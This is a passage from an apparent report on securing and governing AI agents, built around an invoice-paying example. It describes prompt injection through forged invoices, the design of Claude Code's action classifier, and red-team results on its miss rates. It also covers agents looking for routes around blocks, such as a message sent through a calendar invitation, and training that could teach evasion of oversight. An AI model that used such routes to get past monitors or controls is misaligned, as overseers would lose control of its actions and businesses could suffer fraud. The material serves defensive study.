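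A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two restrictions in Claude Code's sandbox. The operating system blocks changes to files outside the project's folder. It also blocks internet access except through a proxy server outside the sandbox, which checks each requested site against a list. Both restrictions also apply to any program that the agent's commands start.

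A sandbox must restrict both file and network access, because neither restriction is enough alone. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent with a forged invoice. If only file access is restricted, the agent can send the attacker the contents of any password file its rules let it read. If only network access is restricted, the agent can alter a start-up file that the computer later runs outside the sandbox, where the program can reach any site.

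When Claude Code runs in the cloud, Anthropic also keeps the user's real credentials for code repositories outside the sandbox. The agent uses a limited credential to send its request to a proxy. The proxy checks the request, for example to confirm that new code is going to the permitted branch of a project, and only then attaches the real credential. A payment proxy could similarly hold the bank key and use it only for accounts on the confirmed list, so a hijacked agent would not have access to it.

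Much depends on the settings. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a page of user documentation, lists several weaknesses:

- By default, commands can read almost the whole computer, although they can write only to the project's folder.
- The proxy checks the name of the requested site but does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise where it is sending data.
- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has made this an error.
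- The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in file tools rely on permissions instead.

Even a perfect sandbox would let a wrongful payment through, because the payment leaves by the permitted route to the bank.

### Screening what the agent reads

The supplier's email reaches the model as the result of a tool call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code scans such results before the model reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scanner adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The scanner doesn't remove the text, so a genuine invoice with odd wording still reaches the model, but the defence depends on the model following the warning.

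Invoice fraud is hard for any scanner to detect because honest suppliers also write "Our bank details have changed". Checking payments against a list of confirmed accounts gives better protection because it does not depend on recognising a fraudulent message from its wording.

Adversarial resilience also requires developers to attack their own agents, a practice called red-teaming. NIST has warned that defences that withstand known attacks may fail against new ones, so the Singapore group wants red-teaming to continue for as long as the agent is in use. Tencent offers a free tool that scans agents and their connections for security weaknesses.

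### Approval prompts in tiers

The model now produces the call to pay €4,200, and the scaffold can hold the call until a person approves it. Asking a person to approve every call would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so developers sort actions into tiers. Singapore's government guidance gives four reasons to ask: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent's behaviour is unusual, or the user has set a boundary.

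OpenAI described three tiers of control for Operator, its early web-browsing agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers a choice between simple confirmation and returning control to a person, who can correct the details.

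The finance team might allow payments under €5,000 to confirmed accounts, send larger or unusual ones to a clerk, and bar the agent from changing the list of accounts. The €4,200 payment would then need no prompt.

When a prompt appears, the scaffold should copy the amount and account number directly from the tool call. If the agent writes the summary, a hijacked agent can describe a payment to a forger as routine. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to use harmless-looking summaries and to wear reviewers down with repeated requests. NIST compares this fatigue to an older attack, in which criminals send a victim login requests until the victim accepts one.

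### Action classifiers

An action classifier takes over much of the reviewing from the person. Anthropic built one into Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Each tool call goes through a series of checks.

Fixed rules apply first, blocking some calls and sending others to the user. Calls that only read or search files go ahead, as do edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Users can approve certain commands in advance, but auto mode ignores approvals broad enough to let the agent run any program.

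The remaining calls go to the classifier, which is itself an AI model. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning, which clears many harmless calls. Only a few calls need this second review, so the classifier uses less compute than it would if it reasoned about every call.

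The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Removing the results keeps any instructions planted in them from reaching the classifier. The classifier judges whether the user authorised the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a project does not authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

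When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running where nobody can answer a prompt, the session ends instead. This fallback stops an agent from trying variations until one succeeds.

Anthropic has since added categories that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the user's systems. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

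The same design would work poorly for the invoice agent. The classifier would receive the instruction to pay today's invoices and a call to pay €4,200 to an account, but not the invoice or the ledger, so it could not tell whether the account was correct. Ordinary code that checks the account against the confirmed list would work better. Classifiers are more useful for open-ended work such as programming, where no such list is possible.

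### Showing the bank who is acting

The simplest way to connect the agent to the bank is to give it a clerk's password. NIST says that people commonly share credentials with agents in this way, and that doing so undermines accountability. The bank would record the clerk as the payer even if the clerk was on holiday when the agent made the payment.

Delegated credentials keep the two apart:

1. The agent proves its own identity to the company's identity service with a secret key.
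2. The service checks that the finance team has authorised this agent to pay invoices.
3. It issues a token that identifies both the agent and the finance team, and states the permitted action and an expiry time.
4. The bank checks the token and records a payment by the agent on the finance team's behalf.

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the sender to prove that it also has the matching secret key.

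*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a proposal from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would tie an agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model. A service would check that signature at every critical operation. If someone replaced the model, the signature would no longer match, and the company would know that its test results were for a different system.

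The bank also needs to know that nobody altered the request on the way. RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing web requests, lets the bank check this. The sender selects parts of the request, such as its type, its address and a fingerprint of its contents, and arranges them in a fixed order. It signs the result with its secret key and attaches the signature. The receiver rebuilds the same text and checks the signature against the sender's published key. Any change to a selected part makes the check fail. The signature doesn't protect the other parts, so the bank should insist that it cover the amount and the payee.

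OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing web requests this way, and the internet company Cloudflare checks similar signatures for the websites it serves. A valid signature proves where a request came from, but a hijacked agent can still sign a fraudulent payment. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) likewise argues that the identity layer now emerging on the web can establish who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

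Companies can already buy identity services for agents from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, but common practice is still taking shape. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NIST centre NCCoE was still asking how organisations might identify agents. In October, NIST published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Consumer agents are harder to identify than company ones, because a shop has no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to distinguish it from the customer.

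### Records and explanations

The scaffold logs each tool call, with its details and result. The agent should be unable to edit this log, and investigators need to know if anyone else has edited it. In one common method, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes a logged payment from €4,200 to €2,400, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. A thorough intruder could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly store the newest one somewhere else. The method exposes later changes, but it cannot show that an entry was true when it was logged.

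Google points out that logs can contain sensitive data and so need their own protection. This agent's logs would hold suppliers' names and account numbers.

A complete log may still be hard to understand. The Singapore group therefore separates auditability (whether investigators can reconstruct events) from legibility (whether people can follow them). One proposal bundles a summary of the agent's plan with records of its tool calls and the rules it satisfied. A clerk could then read that the invoice matched an order, the goods had arrived and a colleague had confirmed the account in March.

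The agent's own explanation is less reliable than these records. Anthropic's researchers found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. So nobody has a dependable way to fully meet the legibility requirement, although the Singapore group counts it among the best-established in AI governance.

### Monitoring without the agent's word

An agent that has paid the wrong account may report success because it has not detected the mistake. The Singapore group therefore wants monitoring to run independently of the agent. The daily comparison with the bank statement meets this requirement because the bank produces the statement.

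Khan and colleagues propose a more ambitious monitor, which would record the agent's goals, plans and stated confidence as well as its actions, and check for drift from the assigned task. In their example, a healthcare agent assigned to summarise one patient's record begins to query the whole database. The queries are solid evidence because the database can log them independently. But the goals and confidence levels come from the model being monitored, so a monitor that relied on them would depend partly on the agent's own account.

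Memory needs its own controls. The third tool call saved the supplier's account number. If a forged number gets into memory, the agent may use it next month, when there is no suspicious email for a scanner to find. The Singapore group recommends checking information before the agent stores it and keeping earlier copies of the memory to restore. Tencent Cloud runs each session in its own virtual machine and erases the memory when the session ends. For account numbers, a simpler solution is to look them up in the ledger every time.

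### Slowing, stopping and undoing

If the monitor finds a payment to an unknown account, the finance team may not want to shut the agent down completely, because genuine suppliers are waiting to be paid. Khan and colleagues recommend graduated containment. The team could first limit the agent to one payment every ten minutes, then remove its payment tool but still let it read invoices. If the problem continued, the team could cancel the agent's credentials and end its process.

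These switches must work without the agent's cooperation. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw recommends putting them in a separate system that the agent cannot alter. Cancelling the agent's access at the bank is especially dependable because it works even if a copy of the agent is still running.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause new problems. Suppose the agent is stopped after paying the €4,200 but before marking the invoice as paid. When it restarts, it may pay again. Payment systems have long prevented this by giving each payment a unique reference and refusing any payment whose reference has already been used.

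Rollback is meant to undo damage an agent has already done. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions into bundles that operators can reverse as a unit. This works well for a ledger, because databases can restore an earlier state, but it works poorly for a payment to a fraudster, and operators cannot unsend an email to a supplier.

Controls on irreversible actions have to work before the action takes effect. A company can also delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible. For example, if the agent queues its payments and the bank releases them at five o'clock, the team can cancel any of them until then. The drawback is that suppliers are paid a few hours later.

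### When agents work together

The company might later split the job between two agents, one that reads invoices and one that makes payments. The paying agent takes its instructions from the reading agent and may treat them as if they came from the finance team. If the reading agent accepts a forged invoice, the paying agent receives an instruction that looks fully authorised.

Anthropic encountered this problem in Claude Code, where an agent can delegate work to subagents. The classifier now checks each task when the main agent delegates it, while the task can still be compared with what the user asked for. It checks the subagent's actions again at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If so, the main agent receives the results with a warning. Anthropic's service for hosting agents also limits how many agents can run at once and how many times they can pass a task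 on.

These measures work within one company's system. Many suppliers may soon have agents too, and two agents that are each safe alone could still trigger a loop of corrections and repeat payments. Testing for this would require the companies to cooperate, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, has warned that commercial secrecy can hinder such cooperation. The Singapore group describes multi-agent stability as one of its newest principles.

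### Which controls are mature

The controls that agents inherit from security engineering have the most tools available. Operating systems have enforced file permissions for decades, and sandboxes, access tokens and tamper-evident logs also predate AI agents. The Singapore group found the strongest agreement at the design stage, which includes these controls, both among governments and in what developers had built. It found fewer established practices for testing and deployment.

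Approval prompts and kill switches have old equivalents, and many products offer them. Both are simple, but a prompt depends on an attentive person and a kill switch on someone noticing the problem in time. Action classifiers are newer. Anthropic's description of its own is unusually detailed, but it covers only one product and comes from that product's developer.

Four areas are weak, including interactions among agents and the supply chain of tools, where the Singapore group left problems open. For example, an outside firm that hosts a tool for looking up orders could change the description the model reads after the finance team has approved it. A team can reject altered descriptions by comparing fingerprints, but that would not reveal a change in the software behind them. The group says current practices treat tools as if they stayed the same.

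Agents that learn from experience are similarly difficult to monitor. A monitor compares an agent's behavior with how it behaved in testing, but these agents are supposed to change, so the monitor has to distinguish improvement from deterioration. Shanghai AI Lab has shown that events stored in memory can make self-improving agents less safe.

The stages that the group covered do not include retiring an agent. A company that stops using its invoice agent must cancel the agent's credentials, end its background tasks and any subagents, and delete or export its data. The company must also preserve evidence that investigators might need later, which may conflict with deleting the data. If the company forgets to cancel a credential, an intruder or another agent may find it and gain access to the bank.

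Research is thin in some of the same places. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells by the part of the system they concerned and how quickly the threat took effect. The six cells for slow or dormant threats to groups of agents, supply chains and governance held 6.3% of the entries, compared with the 21% that an even spread would have put there. Seven cells contained no published defence, although three of those contained documented attacks. No benchmark in the survey tested threats that build up across sessions, such as a forged account number stored in memory. Chu sorted the papers alone. The survey also largely left out industry reports, so it may have missed defences that companies have.

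### What the ten principles leave out

The Singapore group limited its report to compromised, misused or malfunctioning agents. It left out agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue the wrong goal, as well as harm that spreads through society to people who have nothing to do with the agent. It also did not look for new kinds of hazard.

Some of the controls, such as the bank's daily limit and credentials that expire, still help when an agent has the wrong goal. Others depend on the agent's cooperation. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a call, the agent is told not to work around the block, but an agent determined to finish its task could ignore that instruction and look for a route that no rule covers. The agent that sent a message through a calendar invitation found such a route.

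## What standards, laws, auditors and insurers require

Few laws specify which of these controls a company must apply to an invoice agent. Most of what governments and industry groups have written about agents is voluntary guidance. Some general laws do bind the company, and a customer or insurer may require certain controls before signing a contract.

### Voluntary guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published guidance with more than 100 recommendations, some of which go further than the controls described so far. For example, the agencies say a company should keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. If an agent asks to delete a log, a person should review the request before the deletion goes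 ahead. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

Nobody checks whether a company follows this advice. The agencies disclaim liability for any loss that results from relying on it, and they give no figure for how much any of the measures reduces risk. They admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. At least one recommendation, having redundant agents check each other's outputs, may also be weaker than it looks, because two agents can fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs often do.

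The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks has not been relaxed since May. It also appears in the Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the centre updated in September.

In the United States, NIST has several projects on agents under way but has finished little that a deployer could follow. It launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February, promising voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, and research on agents' identity and security. In May, an official at NIST's AI centre said it still had to work out how to help adopters judge which system suits them, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

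NIST's control overlays would probably be the most useful product for a deployer. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must apply to their own systems and private companies may adopt. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. (The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) NIST published the concept in August 2025, but by late October 2026 it had released only an annotated outline of one overlay, for predictive AI.

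In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and asked for comments by December 18. The taxonomy's shared vocabulary helps a finance team compare two sellers' security claims, but it does not require either seller to do anything. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), released in October, is also voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

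Singapore's media and technology regulator launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework reads like a handbook for managers. Under it, a company should limit an agent's risks in advance, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users. Following the framework is voluntary, but the company remains legally responsible for what its agents do.

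OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published a list of the top ten security risks for agents. It starts with attacks that hijack an agent's goal and includes misuse of tools, abuse of privileges and poisoned memory. A finance team could use it as a checklist when writing tests. But the list is based on experts' judgement, so the team can't use it to estimate how often these problems occur.

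China's guidance is broader. In September 2025, a national standards committee released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which groups risks by their source. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 are binding, but on AI they add a general commitment by the state to monitor risks and strengthen supervision, not rules for how deployers should control agents.

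### How the EU AI Act treats agents

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers agents, although it never defines the word "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that legislators chose a functional definition of "AI system" so that they would not have to revise it for each new design. An agent meets every part of that definition. The Act treats the model inside an agent separately, so the model developer and the agent developer have different duties, and the deployer has a third set.

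The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Most are in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Four of the Act's articles matter most for agents.

| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system | For an agent that screens job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Automatic records of events throughout the system's life | A log of which applications it read and how it ranked them |
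| 14, human oversight | People who understand its limits and can override or stop it | A recruiter who can reverse a rejection before the email goes out |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Consistent performance and resistance to errors and attacks | Tests with CVs that contain hidden instructions |
| 26, deployers' duties | Trained overseers, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | An employer that appoints a trained recruiter and stores the logs |

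Agents make several of these requirements harder to meet. Nannini and colleagues argue that under Article 15, developers need to restrict an agent's privileges with controls outside the model, as security researchers have also concluded on technical grounds. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could teach an agent to evade the oversight that Article 14 requires.

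Under the Act, a change that the developer did not plan for and that affects a system's compliance is a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. This is a problem for agents that change through use. For example, the recruitment agent might store notes on past hiring decisions and gradually begin to prefer applicants from certain universities. Nobody would have decided to modify it, and perhaps nobody could say when it changed. Nannini and colleagues interpret the Act to mean that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour changes in ways that cannot be traced. The AI Office, the EU body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance on agents by early 2026.

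### Why the invoice agent is not high-risk

The paper includes a table of common agents and the laws that apply to them. One agent extracts data from invoices, checks it against purchase orders and triggers payment, much like the agent in this report's running example. The main law that applies is the EU's data protection regulation, because invoices contain details of employees and suppliers. The agent would become high-risk under the AI Act if the company also used it to assess people's creditworthiness.

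The Act classifies systems mainly by whose safety or rights they could affect, and much less by how much money they could lose. An agent that can pay out millions may therefore be subject to fewer requirements than one that sorts CVs. Agents that write code, do research or draft sales emails usually fall outside the high-risk rules for the same reason. Some agents outside those rules must still meet a transparency rule. For example, if the invoice agent writes to a supplier's clerk, the clerk should be able to tell that the sender is an AI system.

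Nannini and colleagues advise agent developers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory is useful even to a company with no high-risk agents, because adding a single tool can change an agent's legal status.

### Delays and enforcement

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers then settled on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

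One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into specifications engineers can follow. By early 2026, only the standard on quality management had been through public consultation, although the European standards bodies aimed to finish the set by the end of the year. The working draft on cybersecurity did not yet reflect OWASP's top ten for agents, which came out after the draft was written.

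Even when the rules apply, outside checks before release will be uncommon, because for most of the listed uses the developer assesses its own system and declares that it complies. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These fines are a much stronger incentive than any voluntary guidance, but enforcement comes mainly after something has gone wrong.

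### Who is liable for a wrongful payment

Liability law can also give a company a reason to control its agents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim compensation for harms such as injury or damaged property, so a company whose agent paid a forger could not use it to recover the money.

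That company would have to rely on its contracts and ordinary law, which fit agents imperfectly. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes people can foresee and control the risks of their activities. A company's responsibility for a failure by a machine or a human representative usually depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and what precautions the company took. Both are harder to judge when an agent chooses its own methods.

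Knowledge is also split across the supply chain. The model developer may know of a weakness and keep it confidential, while the finance team knows how it uses the agent but not where the model tends to fail. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators to oversee suppliers too, with the company using the agent still primarily responsible. This conclusion runs against the apparent interest of Microsoft, a large AI supplier that helped fund the research.

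A United Nations model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to adopt, makes a company responsible for its automated system's transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the invoice agent agreed to an ordinary but bad deal, the company would have to honour it.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

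In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. It set out four commitments without dates, and the companies agreed to deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
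- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December commitment by signing a contract, long before anyone outside had examined a model. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration has presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. The administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

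An auditor also needs a standard to audit against and someone to vouch for its competence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors, under the heading of a "giant loophole". Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation. The concern is still reasonable, because each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Boeing's role in checking the 737 MAX showed the danger of giving a manufacturer too much influence over its own oversight.

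For the finance director, the accord's main limitation is that it covers only six large companies. It sets no requirements for deployers or for the many smaller firms that build agents on those companies' models. An audit of a model developer could find strong safety controls without showing whether a particular invoice agent can pay an unconfirmed account.

### Certificates for agents

A company that wants evidence about a particular agent can ask the seller for a certificate, but the certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses and treats risks. A seller could follow all these procedures well and still produce an agent that pays forged invoices.

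AIUC-1 is a newer standard specifically for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup. It covers security, reliability and accountability, among other areas. Certification involves repeated technical tests as well as a document review, which makes it more relevant to a deployer than a certificate for management procedures alone. The startup also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a reason to care whether the standard prevents losses, although it earns more if many companies get certified.

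Turning a requirement into a test involves many judgements. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the audit firm Eticas, count at least 74 lists of AI risks and find that almost all of them only name the risks. They show how their method handles one risk, the leakage of personal data, which seven outside frameworks address, including AIUC-1 and the EU AI Act.

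Eticas's example uses published benchmark results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The tester includes someone's email address in the model's input, then checks how often the model reveals it. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when it was given no examples of a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas converts these rates to severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. It bases the grade on the worst score, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

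An average of 45% would have hidden the fact that the protection works only against someone who barely tries. The thresholds also depend on the kind of leak. Leaks of training data reach the top severity at a rate of 30%, compared with 60% for data a user has just supplied, because the user doesn't know that the training data is exposed.

A similar audit of the invoice agent would use forgeries of increasing quality and report the results for each kind. The Eticas example is only a demonstration on an old model without tools, and the firm describes its thresholds as a first attempt. It keeps most of its thresholds for other risks private, so a customer who receives a B for one of those risks cannot recalculate the grade or compare it with a B from a different auditor. The finance director should ask for the test results as well as the grade.

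### How an insurer would price the invoice agent

Insurers have a financial reason to find out whether controls work. To price a policy, an insurer multiplies the expected number of losses in a year (the frequency) by their average size (the severity), then adds a margin for costs, profit and the risk that the estimate is wrong.

In the earlier example, the invoice agent made one wrongful payment of €8,000 every two months, for an expected annual loss of 6 × €8,000 = €48,000. If the insurer needs 35% of the premium for its margin, it must charge €48,000 / 0.65, or about €74,000 a year. A company would do better to bear such small, regular losses itself and insure against a rare loss of perhaps €500,000. The policy could exclude the small losses through a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays.

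Even the frequency of small losses is hard to estimate from one company's records. Suppose the company counted six wrongful payments last year, and that they occur independently at a steady rate. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.2 to 13.1 a year, so the expected annual loss could be from €18,000 to €105,000. If an insurer had records from 100 similar companies with 600 losses between them, the range would shrink to between €44,000 and €52,000 per company.

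Insurers have far less data on AI agents than on cars. Agents have a short history, and companies have little reason to publish their losses. Existing loss records also become less useful whenever a developer replaces the model. For a rare loss of €500,000, an insurer may have no relevant cases and have to rely on judgement.

Firm limits make the severity of a loss easier to estimate. Because the bank limits payments to €20,000 a day, the insurer only needs to know how quickly the company checks its bank statements to calculate the most the company could lose through payments before someone notices.

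### One flaw, many claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay €10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than €20 million is less than 1 in 500, so moderate reserves are enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and the only danger is a single flaw that an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each year. The expected annual cost is still €10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in a year when an attacker finds the flaw. If it charged each customer the same premium as before, the first such attack would bankrupt it.

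Real agents fall between these extremes. Companies give them different tools and permissions, so one attack would not work on all of them. But so many agents share a few underlying models that an insurer cannot spread the risk just by finding more customers. It can instead cap its total payout for a single cause, limit how many of its customers use the same model, or exclude AI altogether.

### Policies and exclusions

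Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a broader exclusion for policies such as those that protect company directors, and it applies to almost any use of AI.

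Some insurers sell cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian firm that works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling liability cover for AI failures in 2025. Its policies depend on an outside assessment of the customer's system.

A company's insurance policies could still leave a wrongful payment uncovered. Crime insurance often covers money that an employee sent because a fraudster deceived them. If the fraudster deceived an agent with a fake invoice that no employee saw, the insurer might refuse to pay, depending on the policy's wording. The finance director should settle this with the insurer in writing before the agent makes its first payment.

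### What agreement among the documents is worth

Many of these documents call for limited access, reliable logs and human control over consequential actions, but their recommendations are not independent. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP and NIST, and two of them, the American agencies NSA and CISA, also wrote the October practices for incident response with NIST. Ten documents that recommend the same control may therefore reflect only a few separate judgements.

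The frameworks agree on what companies should do, but this doesn't establish that the measures work. For example, every framework could require a clerk to approve large payments, and an auditor could confirm that the approval prompt appears each time, but the clerk might still miss a wrong account number.

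## Laboratory tests of agents and their defences

Researchers use laboratory tests to estimate how often a control works. They put an agent in a staged situation, such as a mailbox that contains a malicious email, run it many times and count the failures. The results depend heavily on which situations the researchers choose.

### No successes in 720 attacks

In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs measured how well several coding agents resisted prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the work to test Claude Code's auto mode and published the results in August. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times against each model, for a total of 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the laboratory, for example by leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

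| Agent | Successful attacks without the automated check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These figures are for Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. OpenAI updated Auto-review, its automated check, shortly before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

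None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If they were all independent, the formula for failure-free trials gives 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario presented the same attack to the same model. If those runs always came out alike, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to 3/72, or about 4%. A company that faced 100 similar attacks a year could expect fewer than one success every two years under the lower limit, but could not rule out four a year under the higher one.

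The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. Without it, only two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded against the Claude models, so the clean result is mainly evidence about the models. Far more attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without auto-review, which cut the success rate by about 70%.

Both upper limits assume that future attacks will resemble the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a criminal could keep adjusting an attack to the current one. The programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the results. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher later that month published an attack from outside the set that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate (anything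 from about 15% to 95% would fit), but they are enough to show that the rate for new attacks is not always close to zero.

Contests with live attackers avoid some of the limits of a fixed test set. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan held, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the average model faced about 21,000 attacks, so failures could have been very rare.

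Test results also depend on the attackers' skill. In a broader contest in November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants got any model to break its rules, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. An average over all participants therefore understates the threat from the most skilled attackers.

### Testing the classifier directly

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the action classifier inside auto mode during a two-week project with Anthropic. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing methods. Apollo inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier blocked them. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo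 then tested the classifier again.

The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across two combined sets of attacks, one that Anthropic had seen and one that Apollo kept back. The second set is better evidence because Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to fit it. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Starting from a miss rate of 12%, these changes would leave a rate of about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind.

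Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The choice of attacks can greatly change the measured miss rate. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

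*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of auto mode independently of Anthropic. In its 128 scenarios, the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were deliberately ambiguous. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real traffic. Part of the difference arises because *Measuring the Permission Gate* also counted file edits that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, so its result describes the whole permission system on hard cases.

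A deployer has to judge which of these figures is closest to its own situation. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a month and ten of them are dangerous. At a miss rate of 7%, a dangerous call would get through roughly every six weeks. At 81%, about eight would get through every month. Vague instructions push a company's miss rate towards 81%, and the company can make them clearer without waiting for a better classifier.

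### Cheating without an attacker

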